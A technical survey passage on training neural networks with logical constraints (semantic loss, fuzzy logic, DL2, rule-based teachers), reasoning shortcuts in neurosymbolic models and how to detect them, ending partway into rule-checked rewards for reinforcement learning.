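Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as an independent toss of a biased coin, with the network's probability as the chance of "yes". Their penalty, the semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the results satisfy the constraint.

Suppose a network has to say how Ana is related to Ben, and gives "parent" 0.7, "child" 0.2 and "unrelated" 0.3. The constraint is that exactly one of the three is true. Three combinations satisfy it:

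| Parent | Child | Unrelated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.392 |
| no | yes | no | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042 |
| no | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072 |

They add up to 0.506, so the loss is −ln 0.506 ≈ 0.68. The loss falls at a rate of 0.36 as "parent" rises, 0.73 as "child" falls and 0.75 as "unrelated" falls. On an unlabelled pair, training on the semantic loss therefore raises the probability of the answer the network already ranks highest. If Ana is really Ben's child, this step moves the network further from the right answer, so the method needs a network that is already right most of the time. Xu and colleagues likewise don't expect similar benefits without a strong underlying model.

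Xu and colleagues chose the logarithm because it follows from a list of requirements. Two formulas with the same logical meaning must get the same loss, and making a constraint stricter must never lower the loss. A constraint that fixes a single output must give the ordinary classification loss, so if the network gives "Ana is Ben's parent" a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, the same as with a label. They proved that, apart from a constant multiplier, no other function meets the full list.

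The loss is difficult to compute when there are many outputs. Three outputs have only eight combinations, but the 24 links of a 4-by-4 grid have about 17 million. Xu and colleagues compile the constraint into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the calculation. The time needed to compute the loss and its gradient is then proportional to the circuit's size. For "exactly one of n labels", that size grows only in proportion to n. For some other constraints, the circuit is too hard to build.

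In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) avoid circuits by rounding each probability to 0 or 1 and checking the rounded answers against a matrix with one row per rule. Rounding normally blocks the gradient, because a small change in the probability rarely changes the rounded value, so they ignore the rounding on the backward pass. This method does not compute the exact probability, but a graphics processor can check many examples at once. In one task, the network sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their sum. Nineteen rules, one for each sum from 0 to 18, list the pairs of digits that produce that sum.

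As with Abu-Mostafa's hints, a network can reach zero semantic loss without learning much. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, showed this with two yes/no outputs of which exactly one must be "yes". When they started the model with nearly all its probability on one of the two valid answers, the semantic loss left it there. They propose penalising the distance from a distribution that gives every valid answer equal probability, and in their test this reached an almost even split from every starting point. The penalty suits tasks where several answers are acceptable, but it pushes the network towards spreading probability over several answers even when each input has only one right answer.

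### Fuzzy logic and DL2

Fuzzy logic offers a cheaper penalty. It gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. Logic Tensor Networks, a system that Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016, works this way: neural networks supply the truth values of simple statements, and the formula combines them. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared many versions of the arithmetic, including these two:

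| | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | a × b | the larger of a + b − 1 and 0 |
| A or B | a + b − a × b | the smaller of a + b and 1 |

The constraint that exactly one of "parent", "child" and "unrelated" is true can be written as "at least one, and no two together". If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, the product version gives the constraint a truth value of 0.53, close to the exact 0.506. The Łukasiewicz version gives 1, because the probabilities add up to 1.2, which the formula caps at 1, and each "not both" condition also reaches 1. The constraint then counts as fully true, so training gets no signal from it. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one". The first always came out at 1, and the second differed from 1 by less than 0.01.

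The loss can also depend on how a formula is written. With product arithmetic, if "A" has a truth value of 0.7, "A and A" has a truth value of 0.49, although they mean the same thing. The semantic loss is the same for both.

Fuzzy logic adds rules about whole collections of objects, such as "every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest". If a rule covers 100 objects and is 98% true of each, the Łukasiewicz version of "every" adds up the truth values and subtracts 99. The result is below zero, which counts as completely false, so small improvements make no difference. Taking the logarithm of the product of the truth values avoids this and behaves like the ordinary classification loss. Van Krieken and colleagues concluded that many operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for training. The combinations of operators that improved most on ordinary supervised training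 no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic.

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns comparisons between numbers into penalties. Suppose the constraint is that a first probability is at most 0.05 or a second is at least 0.95, and the network gives 0.9 and 0.2. The first is 0.85 too high and the second is 0.75 too low. DL2 adds these gaps for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so the penalty here is about 0.64. Because it works with comparisons, DL2 can handle constraints on quantities, such as the rule that the direct distance between two places is never longer than a detour. Dash and colleagues note that it can also search for inputs that satisfy a set of constraints, which is useful for finding faults in a trained network.

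### Imitating a corrected copy

In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) use logic rules to correct the network's predictions and train the network to imitate the corrected predictions. They call the corrected predictions the teacher and the network the student, and compute a new teacher at every training step.

Their main example was judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the clause B decides. Take "The acting is good but the plot is dull". Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.6 chance of being positive, but the clause after "but" only 0.1. Hu and colleagues' formula then makes the rule 0.55 true if the label is positive and 0.95 true if it is negative. The teacher multiplies the network's probability for each label by e^(−6(1 − r)), where r is the rule's truth value,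 and rescales:

- Positive: 0.6 × e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.040
- Negative: 0.4 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.296

After rescaling, the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.12. The student trains on a mixture of the true label and the teacher's prediction. The teacher's share starts at zero, because its predictions are poor while the network is untrained, and reaches 40% after ten passes through the data.

On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Hu and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student, and to 89.3% for the teacher, which applies the rule to each new sentence. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points. They found that a plain network trained on whole sentences scored from 83.5% to 87.2% depending only on the starting point. The table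 gives their averages for Hu and colleagues' comparison.

| Training | Rule applied to new sentences | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Labels and teacher | No | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Labels only | Yes | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Labels and teacher | Yes | 88.8% | 89.1% |

Imitating the teacher therefore added about 0.3 points overall. Nearly all of the benefit came from using the rule at run time, which a training-only method can't do. Krishna and colleagues replaced the network's word representations with those from ELMo, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. In a version trained only on whole sentences and without the rule, this raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.9% overall, and from 78.7% to 86.5% on "A but B" sentences. Adding the rule to this version made little difference. A developer who starts from a pretrained model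 should first check whether it already follows the rule.

The approaches compare as follows:

| Method | Constraints it can express | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over yes/no outputs | Building the circuit, which can be impractical |
| Fuzzy logic | Also "every" and "some" over a finite set of objects | Cheap arithmetic, but the operators need testing |
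| DL2 | Comparisons between numbers, joined by "and" and "or" | Cheap arithmetic |
| Rule-corrected teacher | Rules with a confidence for each, including rules that link several outputs | A few extra runs of the network, or slow sampling when a rule links many outputs |

All four can use unlabelled data, but Hu and colleagues found that the student performed well only if it also imitated the teacher on the labelled examples.

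Many applications need only simple rules. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, group methods by how expressive their logical language is, starting with rules between two labels, such as "every shark is a fish". They also describe networks with a final layer that makes violations impossible. A penalty in the loss function only makes violations less likely, so it is unsuitable when a single violation would be dangerous.

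### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

An if-then rule is true whenever its premise is false. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.9 to the premise and 0.2 to the conclusion of the rule "if Ana is Ben's parent, then Ben is Ana's child". The rule fails only if the premise is true and the conclusion false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it holds with probability 0.28. The semantic loss is −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27. This loss falls at a rate of 0.9/0.28 ≈ 3.21 as the conclusion's probability rises, and at a rate of 0.8/0.28 ≈ 2.86 as the premise's probability falls. The network can therefore reduce the loss almost as quickly by lowering the probability that Ana is Ben's parent as by raising the probability that Ben is her child.

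The balance is worse when the network gives the conclusion a very low probability. Training changes the raw score behind each probability, and changing the score has little effect on a probability close to 0 or 1. For ordinary yes/no outputs, the gradient in this example has size 0.51 for the conclusion's score and 0.26 for the premise's. If the conclusion starts at 0.01 instead of 0.2, the sizes are 0.08 and 0.82, so training mostly lowers the premise's probability.

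Fuzzy versions of "if-then" differ in how they divide the correction between lowering the premise and raising the conclusion. The table uses the same probabilities and shows how strongly each version's truth value responds to each change.

| Version | Truth value | Lower premise | Higher conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach (1 − a + a × c) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
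| Goguen | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Gödel | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |

Gödel's version never changes the premise, but lowering the premise is often correct. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that all ravens are black. If a classifier reports a raven that isn't black, it has most likely mistaken some other object for a raven, because the world contains far more non-black objects than ravens. With a premise of 0.1 and a conclusion of 0, Gödel's version would still push the conclusion up, although the network's outputs indicate that both are probably false. The rule can't determine whether the premise or the conclusion is wrong in a particular case, so that information has to come from the data.

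Li and colleagues rewrite "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and measure how far each half is from being true, as S₁ and S₂. The penalty is τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂, where the weights τ₁ and τ₂ are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts these weights separately for each example, together with the network, so one example can come to satisfy the rule through a true conclusion and another through a false premise.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every picture of a 6 and instead gave the network the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. The table shows averages over five runs, with rule satisfaction measured on pictures of a 6.

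| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule true | Rule true because the network answered "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Networks trained with the semantic loss or DL2 satisfied the rule almost perfectly but never recognised a 6. They satisfied it by not classifying rotated 6s as 9s. Li and colleagues' network learned to recognise 6s from the rule and performed as well as a network trained with all the labels. The labelled 9s probably helped, because classifying too few images as 9s would increase the loss on them.

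A low violation rate is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a rule. The developer should also count how often the premise is true, and how often the network gives the right conclusion in those cases. Even then, the network may be reaching correct final answers from wrong intermediate concepts.

### What theory predicts

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) found in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* that a penalty has one good and one bad effect on a classifier's error.

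The good effect is on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. The gap tends to be larger when the set of networks that training can choose from is flexible enough to fit random labels. A penalty confines the choice to networks that rarely violate the constraint. This smaller set fits random labels less well, so the upper bound on the gap is lower. The benefit is greatest when few networks come close to satisfying the constraint.

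The size of the effect depends heavily on the constraint. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier with a constraint that rules out one label for every input. With ten labels and 1,000 examples, the constraint lowers their bound on the set's flexibility from 0.100 to 0.097 at best.

The bad effect is bias, and the argument takes only two steps. Let R be a network's error rate and V its violation rate, and let f_w be the network that minimises R + wV. Compare it with f₀, the network with the lowest error. Since f_w has the lowest total,

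R(f_w) + wV(f_w) ≤ R(f₀) + wV(f₀).

V(f_w) can't be lower than the lowest violation rate any of the networks can achieve, V_min, so

R(f_w) ≤ R(f₀) + w(V(f₀) − V_min).

Suppose the most accurate network violates the constraint 4% of the time, and the network that violates it least does so 1% of the time. With w = 1, the penalty can raise the error by up to 3 percentage points, and with w = 2 by up to 6. This can happen even if the constraint is always true, because the network may be unable to represent the correct function exactly. The penalty causes no bias if the most accurate network also has the lowest violation rate, which is more likely when the network is large and the constraint has few exceptions.

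A similar comparison shows that f_w violates the constraint at most 1/w more often than the network that violates it least. With w = 1 this guarantees nothing, since no network can violate a constraint more than 100% of the time. With w = 50 it guarantees a violation rate within 2 percentage points of the minimum, but the bound on the extra error is then 150 points, which guarantees nothing. The theory explains why w involves a trade-off, but choosing w still requires trying different values.

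Wang and colleagues also studied enforcing the constraint on the network's outputs at run time. If the constraint has no exceptions, this either helps or does no harm. If it has exceptions, enforcing it can help only when the network violates it more often than the true answers do. That fits Krishna and colleagues' results, in which the plain network was weak on "A but B" sentences and applying the rule helped a great deal. Krishna and colleagues then asked nine people to rate each of these sentences. On the sentences where the raters agreed most clearly, applying the rule lowered accuracy on average.

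The analysis assumes that the training, unlabelled and test data all come from the same source. It gives no reason to expect better results on longer chains, new combinations or new domains.

### Fewer labels and fewer violations

The clearest benefit of these penalties is that a network can learn from fewer labels. Xu and colleagues used the constraint that every picture shows exactly one digit. For comparison, they tried an entropy penalty, which pushes the network towards confident predictions but contains no logical formula. The table shows accuracy on MNIST.

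| Training | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.5% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| With the entropy penalty | 96.3% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| With the semantic loss | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

With 100 labels, the semantic loss added about 20 points to accuracy, but the entropy penalty alone added almost 18. Most of the gain therefore came from making confident guesses on unlabelled pictures, and little from the logic. With all labels, the semantic loss made no difference, because the network already satisfied the constraint. Similarly, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels and didn't change it with all of them.

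More complex constraints help even when all the training examples are labelled. Xu and colleagues trained one network to mark the links on the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid, with the constraint that the marked links must form a path between the right two points. They trained another to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, with the constraint that the output must be a valid ranking.

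| Task | Valid outputs | Entirely correct outputs | Correct individual yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Paths, with the semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Sushi, labels only | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Sushi, with the semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

Without the penalty, the networks got most individual answers right but almost never produced a valid complete output. With it, their accuracy on individual answers fell by about three percentage points, but they got the complete output right five times as often for paths and 13 times as often for sushi. Most of the valid outputs were still wrong. The networks were small and deliberately simple because Xu and colleagues wanted to show the effect of the loss rather than achieve record results.

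Reducing constraint violations can also make predictions less accurate. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the shortest distance between points in a graph of 15 points. The constraints were that distance is the same in both directions and that a route through a third point is never shorter. DL2 raised the share of predictions that satisfied them from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error rose from 8.90 to 14.21. Li and colleagues' own method reached 69.0% and lowered the error to 7.09.

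### Examples built to break the rules

Minervini and Riedel searched for the inputs on which a network most violates a set of logical rules, and trained it on those. Their models read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One rule is that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. When DAM, one of the three models, found a contradiction between two sentences from its training data, it missed the contradiction in the reverse order 16.7% of the time. For the weakest model, the figure was 46.2%.

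The penalty is the probability of the rule's premise minus that of its conclusion, or zero if the conclusion is at least as probable. If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the penalty is 0.6. During training, a program alters sentences by changing a word or by removing or inserting a phrase. It keeps those that a language model rates as plausible and selects the ones with the largest penalty. The network then trains to reduce the penalty on these sentences, and the search starts again.

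Minervini and Riedel built a test from the sentence pairs in an ordinary test set on which a model broke the rules most badly. They added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. On 1,000 pairs chosen from DAM's own failures, training with the penalty raised DAM's accuracy from 51.7% to 79.4%. This overstates the gain, because choosing a model's worst failures guarantees a low starting score. Pairs chosen from the other two models' failures give a fairer test, and on those two sets DAM improved from 60.9% to 70.1% and from 75.3% to 86.0%.

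Accuracy on the ordinary test barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.4%. The network became less prone to the kind of mistake the rules describe, as Asai and Hajishirzi's network did when they added derived questions to the training data. The penalised models had also trained for ten extra passes through the data, and Minervini and Riedel report no comparison with models given the same extra training without the rules.

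### Tests on data from another source

After training the networks on MNIST without labels for the 6s, Li and colleagues also tested them on USPS, a separate collection of handwritten digits.

| Method | MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 75.4% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 69.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 80.2% |
| All labels, no rule | – | 82.1% |

The semantic loss and DL2 made the network less accurate on USPS than it was with no constraint, and the loss of accuracy was larger than on MNIST. A network that has learned to predict that a rule's premise is false seems to do the same on new data. On USPS, Li and colleagues' method gained 4.8 points over the network trained only on labels. It had gained 9.4 points on MNIST, so its accuracy fell by more between the two datasets than that of the network trained only on labels. The rule taught the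 network to recognise a digit for which it had no labels, and the network kept part of that ability on USPS, but the rule did not make it less sensitive to the change of source.

Few studies test whether a logical penalty helps a network generalise beyond the distribution it was trained on. Xu and colleagues tested only on held-out data from the same source as the training data, as did Hu and colleagues. Marra and colleagues cite gains on longer additions, but these came from training neural and symbolic parts together, so they don't show that a penalty alone would help. A direct test would train a network with the penalty on chains of two or three facts, give a control the same unlabelled data with an entropy penalty instead, and compare the two on chains of five or six.

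## Networks that satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts

In Li and colleagues' experiments, some networks satisfied a rule by treating its premise as false. A network can also obey the rules and answer correctly every time while assigning the wrong meaning to the concepts it reasons from. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It can happen when the training data label only the final answer and not the intermediate concepts that the rule connects to it.

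### Two sums with sixty solutions

The usual example is the handwritten-digit task from the previous section, where a network learns to read two digits from their sum alone. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey from July 2026, consider training data with only two kinds of example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could fit these by reading every digit correctly, or by reading them like this:

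| Picture | Reported digit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

The sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5, so the loss is as low as it would be with the correct digits. But given a 4 and a 2, this network reads 3 and 1 and answers 4 instead of 6.

The network can read a 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads a 5 as whatever brings the total to 9. It can read a 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as it reads a 2 as whatever brings the total to 5. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 readings that fit the data perfectly, and only one is right. More pictures of the same two sums would not rule out any of them.

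### The definition and the causes

Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) differs from g for at least one g. In the example, g = (4, 5), α(g) = (3, 6), and β is addition. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) that the number of shortcuts is the number of α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) throughout the training data, minus one for the correct reading. This gives 59 shortcuts for the four digits in the example. The formula assumes that each input has one correct reading and that each set of concepts leads to one label.

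The rule itself is the main cause. Suppose the concepts are two yes/no facts, A and B, written as 1 and 0. If the label is 2A + B, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so both facts can be read off the label. If the label is "A or B", three combinations give the same answer, and the network can confuse them without getting the label wrong. Real rules are often of this kind. A self-driving car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at the right times.

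Missing combinations make the problem worse. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums would leave only the correct reading, because the first determines the 5 and therefore the 4, and the second determines the 3 and therefore the 2. But if the label indicates whether two bits differ, 15 shortcuts survive even when training includes all four combinations of bits.

The network's architecture also affects whether it learns a shortcut. A network that processes both pictures together can swap their digits without changing the sum. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every possible pair of digits and examined 30 near-perfect ones for each of three methods. Between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network had to process each picture separately. In the two-bit task, separate processing reduces the 15 shortcuts to one, in which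 the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

Labelling the concepts in the training data would solve this problem, but developers usually leave them unlabelled because labelling is expensive. They often use a rule to avoid that expense.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

A perfect reasoning shortcut gives the correct label, by definition, on every combination of concepts in the training data. A random held-out test contains the same combinations, so the shortcut causes no errors there. The statistical features that BERT relied on in logic puzzles did cause some errors on held-out puzzles.

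An out-of-distribution test can reveal a shortcut if it uses combinations or rules for which the wrong concepts lead to a wrong answer. The sum 4 + 2 reveals the shortcut in the network above, but 4 + 3 does not, because the network classifies the digits as 3 and 4 and correctly answers 7. A changed rule can also reveal a shortcut. For example, if an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will not stop for pedestrians.

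Marconato and colleagues measured how much accuracy on labels and accuracy on concepts can differ. They compared three methods on sums of two digits, with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all sets of concepts that lead to each label, and applies the rule to new inputs as well. Logic Tensor Networks do something similar with fuzzy logic. With the semantic loss, the network predicts the label itself and uses the rule only during training. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on photographs taken from cars, from which the system must decide which manoeuvres are safe.

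*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks that allow shortcuts. One task uses computer-generated driving scenes, with the ambulance rules as an out-of-distribution test. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a network's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

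| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Labels under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Digit sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Driving photographs | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 | – |
| Generated driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Generated driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
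| Generated driving scenes | Plain network, no rules | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Generated driving scenes | Network using CLIP, no rules | 90 | 43 | 81 |
| Generated driving scenes | Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 |

In the digit results, networks trained with the semantic loss got almost every sum right while misclassifying almost every digit. Random guessing would give a concept score of about 10, so scores near zero mean that the networks misread the digits consistently.

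In the driving results, all five systems did worse under the ambulance rules, but their concept scores do not predict their scores under those rules. The network using CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, did best despite having the lowest concept score. The highest concept score belonged to the worst performer, a concept bottleneck that received labels for some concepts and predicts the action from them. This is partly because Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate concepts from internal activity for the two networks without rules, which adds noise, and because the bottleneck's final layer was too simple for the task. Even so, the table is weak evidence that better concepts improve out-of-distribution accuracy, and the argument for that depends mainly on the logic of the examples.

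Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that shortcuts are harmless if a developer needs only accurate labels on data like the training data. They matter if the rules may change, if another system will reuse the concepts, or if people will rely on the concepts as an explanation. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light acts correctly and gives a false explanation.

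This research studies networks with explicit, named concepts. The survey does not settle whether language models take the same kind of shortcut, because their concepts have no fixed place in the network and no fixed rule connects them to the answer.

### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how many readings still fit the two-sum example perfectly with each remedy, assuming the network processes each picture separately and reads all pictures of a digit the same way.

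| Added to the training | Readings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A penalty for being unable to redraw the pictures | 36 |
| The label "is the first digit greater?" | 15 |
| A third sum, 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| A digit label on one picture of a 4 | 6 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| The product and "is the first digit greater?" | 1 |
| Digit labels on one 4 and one 3 | 1 |

**Labelling concepts** is the most direct remedy, but it can still fail. Marconato and colleagues tested it on the digit sums with 16 pairs, alone and with two other penalties. The redrawing penalty requires a second network to reconstruct the picture from the reported digit and some information about handwriting style. The spreading penalty encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often. The table gives concept scores, again out of 100.

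| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spreading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Redrawing and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Spreading and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough on its own. Combinations largely fixed DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but never raised the semantic loss's score above 62. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the semantic loss's separate layer for predicting labels gives the network extra flexibility. This is a problem for anyone who wants a network that runs without a rule engine, because the semantic loss is the only one of the three methods that doesn't use the rules at run time.

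On the driving photographs, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its label score from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the human annotations were poor, especially those needed for left turns. In the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because a label for a 4 then applies wherever a 4 appears. A large pretrained model could also supply the labels, but according to the survey, such models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

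Adding a task that uses the same concepts helps if the new task breaks the symmetry of the old one. Asking which digit is greater isn't enough in the two-sum example, because the shortcut reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1, which leaves both comparisons correct. Products work much better, since 3 × 6 is 18 and 4 × 5 is 20. But a network trained on both sums and products can still read every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, because it still gets 9 and 20, although the survey claims that the two tasks together leave only the correct reading of these two examples. Adding the comparison removes this swap.

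In a small 2023 experiment with three pairs of digits, networks trained with the semantic loss had a concept score of 0.0 when they learned only sums and 76.1 when they learned only products. Learning both raised the score to 99.8, and the other two methods also scored above 98. Learning both tasks requires a second set of labels, and many applications have no obvious second task.

Redrawing needs no labels, but it only prevents the network from giving two different digits the same name. It does not prevent the original shortcut, which uses four different names for four digits. Redrawing also needs an extra network, and it is impractical for street scenes because redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background.

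**Prototypes** make better use of a few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, convert each labelled picture into a list of numbers and average the lists for each concept to get its prototype. A new picture's probability of belonging to a concept depends on how close its list is to each prototype. Training adjusts the lists so that the predicted concepts satisfy the rule and labelled pictures fall near the right prototype.

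When concept labels are added to an ordinary network, only the rule corrects its predictions for an unlabelled picture. With prototypes, the size of each correction also depends on what the picture resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a dog picture and a rule about which animals are mammals, birds or fish. In an ordinary network, the semantic loss produces corrections of about 1.0 each to "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark". With prototypes, the corrections are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, so they act mostly on the concept that the picture already resembles.

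With one labelled picture per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on digit sums with even-only and odd-only pairs. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94. Labelling ten digits takes little work, but the guarantee behind the method assumes that the pictures of each concept form their own separate cluster, which is plausible for digits and much less so for crowded streets. The survey lists prototypes as preventing shortcuts on three groups of synthetic tasks but not on the driving photographs.

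### How hard it is to prove that a rule is safe

Shortcuts depend on the rule and the combinations in the data, so a developer can look for them before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete.

Once somebody finds a shortcut, it is easy to confirm by checking sums such as 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. Showing that no shortcut exists means ruling out every alternative reading, and even ten digits have 3.6 million one-to-one readings. No known method solves a coNP-complete problem quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly decide whether any logical formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do this.

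The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases can be easy. Takemura and colleagues gave eight rsbench tasks to a logic solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a list of conditions, and each search took less than a second. For the digit sums with even-only and odd-only pairs, the solver found 35 possible readings, only one of which labels every digit correctly. For both driving tasks, it reached their limit of 10,000 readings, so the real number may be far higher. They used only a few artificial examples for those tasks, and a full dataset would exclude some of these readings.

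Simple manual checks for shortcuts, such as swapping each pair of concepts to see whether the rule still holds, can miss some. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three symbols, where each must be one more than the last and 2 is followed by 0. The correct reading is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but the wrong readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy it.

### What to check before training

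The developer needs to write down the concepts, the rule and every combination of concepts in the training data. A solver can then search for other readings that fit. The countrss tool in rsbench counts the readings, and Bortolotti and colleagues used it to show how strongly the number depends on the data. For the rule "all three bits are 1", there are 6 readings, including the correct one, when training covers every combination. With a single training example, there are 48 if its label is "yes" and 336 if it is "no". A developer who doesn't need an exact count can set the solver to stop at the first alternative.

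If the solver finds alternatives, the next step is to identify the concepts on which they differ, because those are worth labelling. Takemura and colleagues give an example with the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Eight one-to-one readings fit. Labelling the 0 leaves two, and also labelling the 1 leaves only the correct one. On the driving photographs, their step-by-step repair had to fix all 21 concepts. A developer who gets such a result before training knows that the rule will save very little labelling.

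The remaining readings also help in choosing test questions. In the two-sum example, 54 of the 59 shortcuts get 4 + 3 wrong. Adding 5 + 2 to the test catches none of the other five, because every shortcut that gets 4 + 3 right also gets 5 + 2 right. A test with 4 + 2 and 5 + 5 catches all 59.

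## Using rules to check answers in reinforcement learning

Developers can also use rules to score a model's answers, so that nobody has to write out a solution. As with the digit sums, the score depends only on the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### One round of training

Suppose a generator writes this prompt: "Ana is the parent of Ben and Eli. Ben is Cora's parent. Eli is Finn's parent. Who are Ana's grandchildren?" The generator applies the grandparent rule to the facts and stores the answer, Cora and Finn. The model then writes several responses, each with reasoning followed by a final answer between two agreed markers. The language-model experiments below used between 4 and 16 responses per prompt, where the number is given.

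The checker reads only the text between the markers and compares it with the stored answer. When a question can have several correct names, one suitable score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's names that are right and R is the share of the right names that it gave. If "Cora" is one of two correct names, a model that answers only "Cora" has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. Alternatively, the checker can give 1 for a complete answer and 0 for anything else.

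GRPO then turns the scores into advantages. With F1 scores, the group's average is 0.54 and the standard deviation 0.36.

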